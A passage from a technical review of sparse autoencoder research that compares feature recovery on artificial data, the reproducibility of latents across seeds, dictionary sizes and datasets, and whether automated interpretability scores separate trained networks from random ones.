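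On Nelson and colleagues' artificial data, one mismatched assumption about the features made an SAE's results much less consistent between runs. They built activations with 768 dimensions by combining 40 of 4,096 random directions at a time, with positive and negative strengths. A TopK latent can't have a negative strength, so a TopK SAE needs two latents for each feature, and theirs had only 4,096 latents. When they trained it repeatedly and paired up the directions from different runs, the average cosine similarity was 0.61. Allowing negative strengths raised it to 0.94. Adding a five-step encoder and a penalty on overlapping directions raised it to 0.999 and almost eliminated the reconstruction error. These scores measure agreement between runs, but runs that disagree can't all have found the true features.

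### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report the most striking failure on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and built each activation from about 20 of them. The features occurred independently, with positive strengths that varied moderately. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so the dictionary size and sparsity both matched the data.

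In one version of the data, all features were equally common. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

The other version had a long tail of rare features, as researchers see in real SAEs. The most common features occurred in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, though the Matryoshka SAE recovered some features of medium frequency and missed some of the most common.

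Counting features understates how well TopK did in the second result, because with these frequencies the most common 43% of features account for about 99% of all feature occurrences. The most common 7–9% account for only 50–60%, so the other three types missed much of what was in a typical activation. The features TopK missed still matter if the aim is to discover something unexpected, because a rare behaviour may depend on a rare feature.

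Curved concepts can't explain these failures, since every feature is a direction by construction. Nor can correlated features, a wrong L0 or a dictionary that is too small. However, the data had unusually few dimensions for its features. By a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, finding which k of n features are present takes about 2k ln(n/k) dimensions, even when the dictionary is known. That is about 200 here, twice as many as the data had. The table compares these data with those of Tang and colleagues, Nelson and colleagues, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger benchmark with related features.

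| Artificial data | Features | Active at once | Dimensions by the rule | Actual dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 203 | 100 |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | up to 10 | 92 | 768 |
| Nelson and colleagues | 4,096 | 40 | 370 | 768 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 34 | 420 | 768 |

Features may be less crowded in real models than in the 100-dimensional data. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. If the model had 73,728 true features and 160 were present at a time, the rule would require about 1,960 dimensions, which is fewer than the activations have.

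The rule doesn't account for the failure of the three types on equally common features, because TopK succeeded on the same data. The rule concerns identifying the features present in one activation, whereas learning the directions draws on many activations. TopK's result shows that those activations contained enough information to learn the directions, but not that the latents were active at the right times. If a one-pass encoder's weights match the true directions, a feature that is present adds about 1 to its latent's score, and overlaps with the other active features typically shift the score by about 0.5. Because nearly 3,200 absent features also have scores, a rough calculation suggests that only about 7 of the 20 highest scores belong to features that are present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of scoring recovery by decoder similarity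 alone for a related reason, which is that a latent's decoder direction can look right while its encoder behaves differently.

Crowding also makes it easy for a wrong dictionary to reconstruct activations well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for a given activation has a cosine similarity of about 0.34, so subtracting its contribution removes about 12% of the squared length. If each later step removes a similar share of what remains, about 9% is left after 20 steps. A careful search could reach an explained variance of about 0.9 with directions unrelated to the true ones, so an explained variance of 0.67 in such a space is weak evidence that a dictionary has recovered the true features.

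Korznikov and colleagues plausibly attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on active latents, which allows fewer alternative solutions in training. But they later call TopK's advantage an artefact of the simplified data, because it didn't carry over to real activations. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage also depends on how crowded the features are. On their less crowded data, SAEs with 16,000 latents recovered 85% of the features with either TopK or BatchTopK and 84% with Matryoshka, counting only matches with a similarity above 0.95.

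In the same test, ReLU and JumpReLU recovered nothing. Their best matches had average similarities of 0.21 and 0.24, not far above the 0.15 or so that 16,000 random directions would give. Poor training settings are a likely cause of JumpReLU's failure. It performed about as well as BatchTopK when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned it for artificial data and adjusted its penalty during training to reach a chosen L0.

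The 100-dimensional experiment therefore shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well without recovering the true features. Its recovery rates are much weaker evidence about SAEs trained on language models, because they depend on how crowded the space is, how common each feature is and how the researchers trained each type of SAE.

### Features with parents, siblings and correlations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to resemble a language model more closely. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be present only when its parent is, and at most one child of the same parent can be present at a time, as with "dog" and "bird" under "animal". Weak random correlations link features across the whole set. The cosine similarity between a feature and the one most similar to it averages about 0.15, compared with about 0.35 in the 100-dimensional data.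 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap about as much as those in SynthSAEBench.

Five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, were trained on 200 million activations at L0 values from 15 to 45. Each latent was matched to the true feature with the closest direction, then scored on how well its activity predicted that feature's presence. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the true labels of the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974.

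The probes' score shows that suitable flat boundaries exist for nearly all of these features, but the SAEs didn't learn them without labels. Unlike in Hindupur and colleagues' clusters, the shape of the receptive field isn't the main obstacle here.

Matryoshka SAEs learned the best features despite poor reconstruction, and they still did when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, frequencies and depth of the trees. But the data suited them, because the trees have the general-to-specific order that Matryoshka training assumes. The SAEs' smallest inner dictionary also had 128 latents, the same as the number of trees.

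Matching-pursuit SAEs, by contrast, reached the highest explained variance of the five types but had poor features. They choose latents one at a time, taking the one that best matches what is left of the activation and then subtracting its contribution. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, explained variance fell for the other types but rose for matching pursuit, even as its features got worse. This is the same effect as in the calculation with random directions, where a thorough search in a crowded space finds combinations that fit well whether or not they are the true ones.

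Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may be why one-pass encoders are so hard to beat in practice. However, Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder did extremely well on artificial data. This may be because its dictionary had room for every feature, whereas the SynthSAEBench SAEs had one latent for every four features. A stronger search may help if the dictionary is large enough to hold the true features, but do harm otherwise.

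Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the small dictionary because they assume that a language model always has more features than an SAE has latents. Most features therefore have no latent of their own, which makes hedging likely. The two researchers accept this, and say that designers should aim for SAEs that find clean features even when there isn't room for all of them. Stronger correlations generally raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1, which is consistent with hedging.

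They conclude from these results that SAEs are limited by their design and training, not by a failure of the linear representation hypothesis. The benchmark supports the first part, because SAEs fall short even when the hypothesis is true. It can't establish the second part for real networks, where curved concepts could add to the same training problems. They also call the benchmark a minimum test, arguing that a design that fails it has little hope of working on a language model. This is reasonable but doesn't strictly follow, because they had to guess the number of features and the strength of the correlations, and a real model could be easier in some respects.

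Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, and reported a different ranking. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK, so the two studies don't conflict over which type is best. Part of their disagreement about Matryoshka may come from how they score SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues start from the true features, so every missing feature lowers the score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start from the latents, so an SAE can score well by representing some features cleanly and omitting the rest. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a third approach on the same data, pairing each latent with the feature whose presence best correlates with the latent's activity, regardless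 of direction.

### Brackets, arithmetic and grammar

Unlike the preceding tests, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) used activations from trained networks and controlled the training text. It used three small grammars: matched brackets of two kinds, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and simple English sentences. A two-layer transformer was trained on each, and over 99% of the strings it produced were valid. The rules that generate the text are known exactly, but how the network represents them is not. The tests can therefore show whether an SAE finds a relevant variable, but not whether it finds the right direction.

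SAEs with a TopK limit found many of the expected variables. In the bracket language, one latent was active when the number of open brackets exceeded a threshold, and others had matching activations on an opening bracket and the bracket that closed it. In the arithmetic language, a latent was active exactly when one more expression was needed to complete the string. The English SAEs had latents for each part of speech. SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activation strengths consistently failed to produce such latents.

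The results were very sensitive to details of training. Menon and colleagues replaced the transformer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and counted how often the transformer still produced valid strings. For TopK SAEs on the English grammar, the average was 92% without normalisation, 81% with normalised inputs, and 0.4% with both inputs and reconstructions normalised. For SAEs trained with the penalty on summed strengths, the average never exceeded about 1%. These averages cover several dictionary sizes and sparsity settings, so poor settings may have lowered some of them. Menon and colleagues see the same dependence on choices built into the training in Locatello and colleagues' study.

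They then tested whether the latents controlled the transformer's output. They gave the arithmetic model unfinished strings and fixed the "one more expression" latent at its maximum, at zero or at minus its maximum. If this latent were the model's counter, a high value should have made the model stop after one expression. In all four reported examples, the model added exactly as many expressions as the string needed, between one and eight, whatever the latent's value. Fixing the adjective latent in the English model had essentially no effect on the mix of words or on whether the sentences were grammatical.

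The arithmetic model must track the count somehow to complete strings correctly. Other latents may carry the same information, as when several latents tile a manifold, and changing one would then make little difference. The result is good evidence against calling that latent the model's counter, but weaker evidence that the dictionary as a whole missed the counter. Menon and colleagues responded by adding a loss term that rewards latents for affecting the output. In preliminary tests this often produced such latents, but the method also assumes that tokens in the same string share underlying factors.

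## Whether the same features return when seed, size or data change

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but researchers can test whether an SAE's results are repeatable, as they would with other measurements. They train a second SAE on the same activations and check whether it finds the same features. If it doesn't, something other than the network affected part of the result.

### Matching two dictionaries

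Two dictionaries can hold the same latents in a different order, so comparing them starts with pairing their latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

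Other researchers use looser rules for matching latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compare only decoder directions and let several latents share a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity to the closest latent, the share of latents whose closest match exceeds 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter count.

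A similarity of 0.7 seems a reasonable threshold for counting two directions as the same feature, at least in the small model Pythia-70m, even though such directions are about 45 degrees apart. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested the threshold in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. When they rotated one dictionary at random, no pair reached 0.7. Real matches were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches were hardly correlated.

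The runs also have to start from different weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly reflect the shared seed. *Aligned Training* (2026) also attributes the stability reported for archetypal SAEs, a design that researchers had proposed as a fix for seed dependence, to shared starting weights.

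### New seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. Two runs shared 42% of their latents, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training raised the overlap, while larger dictionaries and a higher k lowered it.

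At least one of the unmatched latents was interpretable. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1). Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short fragments inside longer words.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. Most latents fell near one of two extremes, returning in nearly every run or in almost none. The researchers then compared SAE types with 16,384 latents each:

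| SAE type | Average active latents | Explained variance | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5.3% |

ReLU SAEs were the most repeatable, as Paulo and Belrose had also found, but they are not necessarily the most accurate. Their runs may agree because they share a penalty on summed feature strengths, rather than because of anything in the network. ReLU SAEs also did badly in some of the tests with known answers, including those on grammars.

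But repeatability reflects something the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply.

In Pythia-70m, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable across three seeds when k, the number of active latents allowed, was 64. The share fell to 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. The activations have 512 dimensions, so codes with 256 active latents are barely sparse, and the theorems that guarantee a unique dictionary rely on sparse codes. Most latents in the k = 256 run were also rarely or never active.

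### Larger dictionaries

Researchers also choose the dictionary size, and changing it changes the latents. Bricken and colleagues found that a larger dictionary replaced a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, with three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. If splitting were the only effect, a larger dictionary would only describe the same content in finer detail.

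Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether features return when SAE size changes by stitching, which means inserting latents from a large SAE into a small one. They sorted the large SAE's latents by their highest similarity to any decoder direction in the small one. In GPT-2, adding latents with a similarity below 0.7 usually lowered the small SAE's reconstruction error, so these latents contributed new information. Adding latents above 0.7 usually raised the error, because they duplicated information the small SAE already contained. These latents helped only when they replaced their counterparts in the small SAE.

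Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents, so the smaller SAE missed much of what the larger one found. One of the unmatched latents was for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 0.48 higher than the larger one's on inputs without the phrase and 0.77 higher on inputs with it.

Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues suggest that the larger SAEs combined concepts so that fewer latents were active, for example by using one latent for "blue square" instead of separate ones for "blue" and "square".

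Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

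Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down further. They argue from stitching that small dictionaries are incomplete, and from meta-SAEs that the latents of large ones aren't atomic. They infer that no dictionary size is the right one, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. They claim only that SAEs don't find canonical units, not that such units don't exist.

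The evidence of incompleteness is stronger than the meta-SAE evidence that latents are made of smaller parts. A meta-SAE is itself a sparse autoencoder, so it represents any input as a sum of directions, and this one explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The parts of "Einstein" make sense, but a network could have a separate Einstein feature whose direction is close to those for scientists and Germany because the concepts are related, and the meta-SAE would split that feature too.

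### The commonest features first

Peng and colleagues argue that real atomic features are compatible with all this variation. According to their recovery principle, a dictionary finds the most common features in its training data, and a larger dictionary also finds less common ones. More exactly, a dictionary with m latents finds any feature whose frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all features after the m-th most common.

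The proof starts with a dictionary containing only the m most common features. Its error comes only from the rarer features it lacks, so the error is small if those features seldom occur. Any dictionary that does about as well must reconstruct combinations of common features accurately. Peng and colleagues show that it can do this only if, for each combination, some set of its directions spans almost the same space as the features in that combination. Where the spaces for several combinations intersect in a single line, that line gives the direction of the one feature they share.

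The proof assumes that the dictionary allows the right number of active latents, that training comes close to the lowest possible error, and that no two features always occur together. A second theorem covers parent and child features. The guarantee is also weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles the number of features it is guaranteed to recover. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the proof guarantees.

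The principle yields three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on their SAEs for two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron:

1. Many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini latents and 69% of the Nemotron latents had matches in all five larger sizes.
2. SAEs trained on different text should share the features common in both. Pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents shared 26–59%. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gave at most 15% and usually about 1%.
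3. General concepts lost to splitting should return in still larger dictionaries. With 2,048 Gemini latents, the one for words starting with "a" was active on only 24% of those starting with "ab". With 131,072 latents, the figure was 95%.

These results fit the theory but test it only weakly. The theory doesn't predict how many latents should persist, so 40% would have fit as well as 70%. Latents could also persist without any atomic features if the method describes the most common patterns first and the same patterns dominate every sample. The return of lost general concepts is a riskier prediction, because on the usual view of splitting, latents only become more specific.

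### Where the two accounts differ

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge as they grow, while Peng and colleagues conclude that they find more and more of one list. The Gemini results are compatible with both:

| Latents | Found again with a new seed | Found in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

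As the dictionary grows, training with a new seed recovers a smaller share of the latents but a larger number of them. The main reported figures, roughly 70% and 30%, seem to conflict mainly because the first is for dictionaries of 4,096 latents and the second for dictionaries of 131,000. At 32,768 latents, the share recovered is 54% for Gemini and 42% for Pythia-160M.

The choice of matching rule explains little of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same result when they matched each latent to its nearest neighbour. Gerasimov and colleagues compared two rules, which picked sets of latents that overlapped by 98%. Peng and colleagues ignore encoder weights, which makes it easier for latents to match and may account for part of the remaining gap between 54% and 42%.

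How often a latent is active explains more about whether it persists. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, Peng and colleagues predicted persistence from how often a latent was clearly active, with scores of 0.80 to 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Larger dictionaries have more rare latents, so their overlap is lower. Lim and colleagues found a much weaker link (0.61), but they had excluded the rarest latents and used only 8,192 in all. They found a better predictor in a latent's closeness to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which scored 0.82.

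It isn't clear how much the kind of model matters, because Peng and colleagues tested only embeddings of whole texts, while other groups' seed studies used activations for single tokens.

The argument over whether latents are atomic units depends more on sparsity than on seed, size or data. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had about 35 to 44 active latents at every size from 768 to 98,304, while Peng and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a dictionary with too few active latents will learn combinations, such as "blue square", instead of single features. Consistent with this, the "a" latent was no longer temporarily lost when the smaller SAEs also had k = 128. The directions for different word beginnings were also almost perpendicular in the largest dictionary, with a median similarity of 0.01, compared with 0.14 in a dictionary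 a quarter of the size.

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found that a higher k makes latents less repeatable. When Peng and colleagues raised k to 128 in their smaller dictionaries, fewer latents persisted in five of six comparisons. They take this as a reason to raise k and dictionary size together, but the right rate for a given model is unknown.

Peng and colleagues' analysis of combined latents also shows how hard it is to tell whether the latents of small or large dictionaries are more basic. In a Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents, one responded both to mathematical transformations and to the *Transformers* film franchise. They wrote its direction as a sum of latents from their largest dictionary, which they treated as stand-ins for atoms. Leask and colleagues did the reverse, writing latents from a large dictionary as sums of directions like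 those in a small one. Both methods produce sensible parts, so being able to break a latent down doesn't establish that its parts are the network's own units.

### More data and different text

Training on more data makes latents more repeatable, even after the usual quality scores have levelled off. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Under Paulo and Belrose's matching rule, a BatchTopK SAE shared 2% of its latents with the reference after 5 million activations, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the figures were 28%, 41% and 47%. Reconstruction with the smaller datasets was already close to the reference SAE's.

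These figures may overstate how much independent runs agree. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs as examples, and two of them have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights.

More data doesn't remove seed dependence entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main SAE on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of latents that almost never reappeared under other seeds levelled off at about 8%.

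The choice of training data matters as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as spread out as possible. The activation vectors in the spread-out samples were 19–29% longer on average. SAEs trained on these samples reconstructed ordinary activations less well, but had better automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons. A researcher who judged by those scores alone would choose training data that misrepresents what the network usually does.

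Changing the training text also changes which latents an SAE learns. Peng and colleagues split their datasets into those built from Wikipedia and the rest, and also at random. Latents that were common in both halves of a split were much more likely to have matches than latents that were rare in one half. An SAE trained on encyclopaedia articles may therefore lack a latent for a concept that appears mostly in conversation, even if the network represents it clearly. Some of the mismatch would probably have appeared if only the seed had changed.

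The training text may also be unfamiliar to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues cite *FaithfulSAE* (2025), in which Cho and colleagues report that SAEs agree better across seeds when trained on text the network generated.

### A shovel and a yellow shovel

Even within one trained SAE, a concept may not activate the same latents when the wording changes slightly. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, gave Gemma 3 models short sentences about an object and then added up to five adjectives. Of the latents active on the noun, 20–60% became inactive, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. Most should have stayed active, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

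Absorption is one possible cause, since a latent for yellow shovels could stop the one for shovels from activating. But Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active on the phrase at an earlier layer, so the network had often computed the information before it disappeared from the code.

The test assumes that the network represents "yellow shovel" as "shovel" plus "yellow". The activation on a noun also contains information about the preceding words and likely next ones, so some latents should become inactive when those change. The finding therefore counts against interpreting the active latents as a list of an object's properties, but it doesn't establish that the SAE misrepresents the network's activations.

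### Arbitrary choices and equivalent descriptions

Two dictionaries trained with different seeds can contain different latents without either being wrong. For example, they may cover the same manifold with different latents, in which case the seed affects only how the description is divided. But if one dictionary has a latent for a concept that the other omits, the seed determines whether a researcher can discover that concept.

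Gerasimov and colleagues think that much of the disagreement is harmless. They built artificial data from 80 features in general positions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Their SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was partly recoverable. Similarly, in GPT-2, the space spanned by one run's unstable latents closely matched the space spanned by another's.

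That space is not small, though, as its effective dimension was about 60% of the full activation space, compared with 80% for the stable latents. Two sets of latents trained on the same activations might also favour the same broad region without describing the same concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that this mechanism produces every unstable latent.

The results from Pythia-70m also complicate the explanation. If interchangeable tilings caused most of the instability, latents in crowded parts of the dictionary should be the least repeatable. Lim and colleagues expected this but found the opposite. A latent in a crowded region could be matched to a neighbour instead of its true counterpart, but matched latents in the most crowded regions had the most similar activity, with a correlation of 0.95.

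The Supreme Court latent looks more like an omission, since its assigned partner represented something else. Stitching could test such cases by adding an unmatched latent from one run to the autoencoder from another and checking whether the reconstruction error falls. Leask and colleagues used stitching to compare autoencoders of different sizes, not different seeds.

Most unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of them, reconstruction and next-word prediction got only slightly worse, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for the unstable ones being less active. Many unstable latents responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. The instability is therefore less of a concern for someone who wants an overall picture of a network than for someone looking for a rare behaviour,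 because a rare behaviour would also add little to the average error.

Researchers can reduce the risk by training several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from multiple runs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. But this method discards rare latents that appeared in only one run, so someone searching for unexpected concepts would do better to inspect the whole pool.

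## Whether the scores can tell real features from random ones

Pooling latents from several runs produces far too many to read, so researchers rely on automatic scores to decide which latents and dictionaries to trust. A high score is evidence of a real feature only if random features score clearly lower. Researchers have tested whether they do by randomising the network and by randomising parts of the SAE.

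### From activating texts to a score

Labelling and scoring a latent takes three steps. Korznikov and colleagues did it as follows:

1. They collected up to 15 texts on which the latent was most active.
2. A language model read these texts and wrote a short description, such as "sentiment terms".
3. A second language model saw only the description and 100 new texts, and predicted which of them activated the latent. Fifty did, at varying strengths, and the other 50 were a random sample of texts that didn't.

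The automated interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing scores 0.5.

This test barely penalizes descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a latent is active only on Danish poetry and the description is "poetry". If 1% of ordinary texts are poetry, the 50 random texts will include an average of 0.5 poems, so a scorer that makes no other mistakes still gets 99.5% right. The test also barely detects absorption. If an "animal" latent is inactive on texts about dogs, its score hardly drops, because few random texts mention dogs.

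Two other standard scores use labelled concepts. Sparse probing measures how well a few latents, often one, identify a concept such as a profession or a language. Researchers pick the latent whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, train a simple classifier on it and report the accuracy.

In RAVEL, the fact-editing benchmark, researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then check whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the first fact and success at preserving the second, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

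### Interpretable latents in an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, comparing each trained model with three randomised versions. The first had the model's weights from before training. The second had every weight matrix replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third was similar to the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

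They also included a control that was meant to fail. They replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. At every model size, the scores for the randomised models were much closer to the trained model's scores than to the noise control's. Explained variance was broadly similar too. On the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with only four active latents and twice as many latents as dimensions reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard SAE, but its interpretability scores were about the same.

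The latents themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If a share pₜ of the activity falls on token t, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent's entropy over tokens is 0 if it is active on one token and 3 if it is equally active on eight. In trained models, the average entropy rose from early to late layers, as one would expect if later latents respond to more abstract concepts. It stayed low in randomised models. In Pythia-6.9B, only the trained version had latents that were both active on many different tokens and well described.

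A label can hide this difference, as one latent from a randomised model shows. The latent's strongest examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", so it was simply responding to the token "Stark". The language model described it as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A reader who saw only that description might think the latent represented an abstract concept of authority. Single-token latents also occur in trained networks. Of three examples that Heap and colleagues give from the trained model, one responds to "Security" and another almost entirely to "Development".

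Researchers replying to these results in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, argued that single-token latents explain much of the similarity in scores, because they are the easiest to describe and predict. They also pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023, on a one-layer model with random weights. The SAE for that model had many latents for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". Other latents were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, and had no sensible interpretation that Bricken and colleagues could find. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training the model gives its activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

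The two studies are compatible, since one relied on people reading the latents and the other on an average score. The average can fall as latents become more abstract, because latents that are active on many tokens tend to be harder to describe. This may be why the trained Pythia-6.9B scored worse in its later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs learn something extra from a trained model.

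### Structure that comes from the text

Interpretable latents can appear in an untrained network because text is sparse before any network processes it. Each position holds one token out of tens of thousands, and a passage deals with only a few topics. Suppose that the input to a layer is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions for properties of the text and z has only a few nonzero entries. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, its output is

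Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the strengths in z are the same and just as sparse. An SAE trained on the output could recover z, and its latents would make sense to a reader, even though the layer has learned nothing.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random network with a ReLU. They compared inputs built from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five present at a time, to random noise with the same mean and variance. At the same explained variance, SAEs needed far less activity to describe the sparse inputs than to describe the noise. After both had passed through the random network, the gap was much smaller. The network had made even the noise look somewhat sparse. A random network may therefore both preserve sparse structure and add some of its own, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

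Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain their statistics, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. A method that uses only activations is likely to find the first kind. A comment on the post gives the example of data that lie along a complicated curve in a plane, and a layer that only rotates the plane. An SAE would split the curve into pieces before and after the rotation, although the layer's computation has nothing to do with the curve.

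In a trained language model, features of the text and features the model uses should often coincide. Patterns in text help predict the next token, so training encourages the model to represent many of them. A latent that describes the text may therefore describe the model as well. But interpretability alone doesn't show that it does, because the latent could be just as interpretable in a model that didn't use the pattern.

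### Random parts in an SAE

Korznikov and colleagues, whose tests on artificial data showed that good reconstruction can go with poor recovery of the true features, also randomised parts of SAEs for real language models. The models were trained as usual, and so was the rest of each SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when the latent should be active.
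- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine when a latent is active stay random. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

The SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama. Probing here uses one latent per concept.

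| SAE | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: RAVEL | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

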